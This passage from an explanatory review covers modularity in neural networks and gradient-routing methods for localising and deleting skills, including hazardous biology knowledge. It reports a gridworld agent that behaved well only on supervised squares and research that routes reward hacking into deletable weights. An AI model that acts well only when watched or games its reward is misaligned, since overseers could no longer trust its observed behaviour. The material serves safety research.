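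Sharing one or two layers between skills worked best. Agents with this arrangement succeeded at killing eight orcs about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for agents whose skills shared no layers or all of them. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that shared early layers learn perception and spatial reasoning that every skill can use, while separate final layers prevent interference. The experiment compares how well agents learn under arrangements the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how a fully shared network divides its weights among skills.

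Skills can also help each other in ways designers don't expect. SCALAR's agents practised only the skills their goal required, and they entered the game's dungeon 58% of the time. Ordinary agents, which earned rewards for every achievement, entered it 77% to 97% of the time. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the difference to the fighting experience those agents gained.

Recurrent networks that learn many tasks at once can develop modules even when nothing in their design separates the skills. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 20 tasks that involved abilities such as memory and decision-making. Clusters of its units specialised in processes that several tasks shared. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and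 Sussillo (2024) found that such networks reuse the same patterns of changing activity across tasks. For example, tasks that involved remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states. When units could have only positive activity, clusters of units produced these patterns, and deleting a cluster damaged the tasks that relied on its pattern.

These modules correspond to steps that tasks share, not to whole tasks. If robot policies have similar modules, that would fit the earlier suggestion that subtraction failed on the LIBERO-Object tasks because those tasks share movements.

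### Can a robot apply a skill to a new object?

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies tie a skill to the object they learned it with. In one scenario, the training data showed a robot rotating a carrot and moving a banana back five centimetres. The researchers then asked the robot to swap the skills, for example by rotating the banana.

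When tests swapped the skills and objects paired in training, two existing VLA models, π0.5 and OTTER, usually chose the right object but repeated the movement they had learned with it. A policy could earn one point each for choosing the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task. On the swapped pairs, π0.5 averaged 38.2% of the available points and OTTER 30.6%, close to the 33% earned by only choosing the right object. The researchers' own model, w²VLA, averaged 91.7%.

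The new model passes the object's location to its action network first, then the name of the skill. Its vision and language encoders stay frozen, and the detailed image features are hidden half the time during training so that the policy can't simply infer the skill from the object's appearance. In the one scenario where the researchers varied the hiding and the order of the steps, the full model scored 94.4% on swapped pairs, compared with 58.3% without the hiding and 55.6% when the skill came before the location.

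"Declarative" knowledge here means recognising and locating objects, and "procedural" knowledge means knowing how to move. The design separates the two, but all the movement skills still share one action network. Tsagkas and colleagues didn't delete or transplant any weights, so the experiment can't show whether rotating and moving back are stored separately. It does show that training data can do little to make a policy separate skills from objects. Each skill always came with the same object, so a policy that tied the two together made no extra mistakes during training.

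### Changing goals and costly connections

Researchers who simulate evolution have offered two older explanations of modularity. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved networks whose goal kept switching between two formulas:

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

Some networks evolved under a goal that switched between two tasks. Both tasks need the same two XOR calculations but combine them differently. These networks evolved modules, which let them adapt to each switch with only a few changes. Networks with a fixed goal usually did not become modular.

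Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can evolve even under a fixed goal if selection favours networks that perform well with few connections. The connections that can be removed with the least loss of performance are often those linking units that handle unrelated parts of the problem.

The penalty in the parity experiments resembles a connection cost, and swapping skills between objects during robot training would resemble a changing goal. Standard training of large policies usually includes neither a strong connection cost nor goals that change this way. But these explanations may not carry over to gradient descent, which is very different from evolution by random mutation.

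### How does gradient routing keep skills apart?

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where a network stores a skill by choosing which weights each training example can change:

1. Label some of the training data and assign each label to a part of the network.
2. Run the network as usual, with every part contributing to the prediction.
3. While working backwards to calculate the gradients, multiply the signals by a mask that depends on the label.
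4. Update the weights with these masked gradients.
5. After training, delete the part that holds the unwanted skill.

If a unit v feeds into later units u, the masked gradient of the error L is

∂L/∂v = Σ_u α(v,u) · (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

where ∂L/∂u is itself already masked. When α = 1, this is ordinary training. When α = 0, the example can't send a learning signal back along that connection.

Masking the gradient at a unit blocks updates to the weights that lead into it, but not to the weights that lead out of it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore mask the gradients of the weights themselves, which can block updates to both.

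Cloud and colleagues also tested gradient routing on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The agent moves around a 5×5 grid and should go to a diamond rather than a ghost. The researchers can check which one it reached only if it ends on a supervised square. The agent can see which squares are supervised, so it could learn to behave well only there. An agent trained with ordinary rewards did this, avoiding supervised ghosts but heading for nearby unsupervised ones.

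The routed policy had two expert networks and a gate that mixed their outputs. If an episode ended on a supervised diamond, only the diamond expert learned from it, and the gate learned to select that expert. Episodes that ended on a supervised ghost trained the ghost expert in the same way, and unsupervised episodes updated both experts and the gate. After training, the researchers steered the policy by using only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares supervised, the steered policy performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

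The routed policy learned the right separation even though most of its training data had no labels. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a part of the network has useful features for a skill, that part also helps predict unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other parts to correct. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the rest of the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. If early specialisation reinforces itself like this in ordinary training, it might help explain why entanglement varies so much between random seeds.

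### What does removal cost, and does it last?

Deleting part of a network can damage its other skills if the network was never trained to work without that part. Cloud and colleagues routed virology-related words to a small part of a language model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting that part raised the error by 1.69 on hazardous biology text, but by 1.94 on general text. The removal became selective only after some fine-tuning on general text. Even after the model was then retrained on two biology examples, its error was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology text, compared with 0.03 higher on general text.

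Later methods switch off the removable part for some of the training, so the network learns to work without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module for each sensitive subject and leaves it switched off for most general text. Ghosal and colleagues give each of about six million Wikipedia articles a random set of 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average, so switching off one article's set barely affects another's.

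These methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Its method, REX, copies the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text updates only the copies, while training on general text updates only the original experts. The researchers then delete the copies and use a light round of conventional unlearning to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains.

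The best baseline for judging whether a skill has been lastingly removed is a model that was never trained on the data, because relearning the skill can't reasonably be slower than learning it for the first time.

| Study | What was removed | Cost to other abilities | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | General learning 5–6% slower | 350 training steps, the same as after strict data filtering; 50 after conventional unlearning |
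| Roland and colleagues | Four sensitive subjects | Close to that of data filtering | About the same as after data filtering |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Harry Potter books | None found on general language tests | Withstood an attack that reversed conventional unlearning in under 10 steps |
| Jin and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Less than 3 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Score on a hazardous biology test rose from 32.4% to 42.8%; from 44.1% to 78.3% after the best conventional unlearning |

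The first three results suggest that the deleted weights held most of what the models had learned about these subjects. The last is harder to interpret because, after the clean-up, Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for standard fine-tuning and delete them again before release. During that fine-tuning, the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who fine-tuned the released model would not have those experts, so they might restore the knowledge more easily.

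When half of the training data had no labels, Roland and colleagues' method removed knowledge better than data filtering did. With the modules off, their model was as good at the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. However, they note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than smaller ones, and that Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

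The evidence on policies is more limited. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) directs reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in unintended ways, into a small set of added weights that developers can delete. If a monitor misses a hack, the hack earns a high reward and updates both the added weights and the weights to be kept. Useful features may also form in the added weights, and deleting those weights sometimes fails to remove the hacking.

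Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. In the parity task, for example, if the combined skill reuses the simple skills' answers, deleting the simple skills would delete the combined skill too, however carefully someone had routed the gradients.
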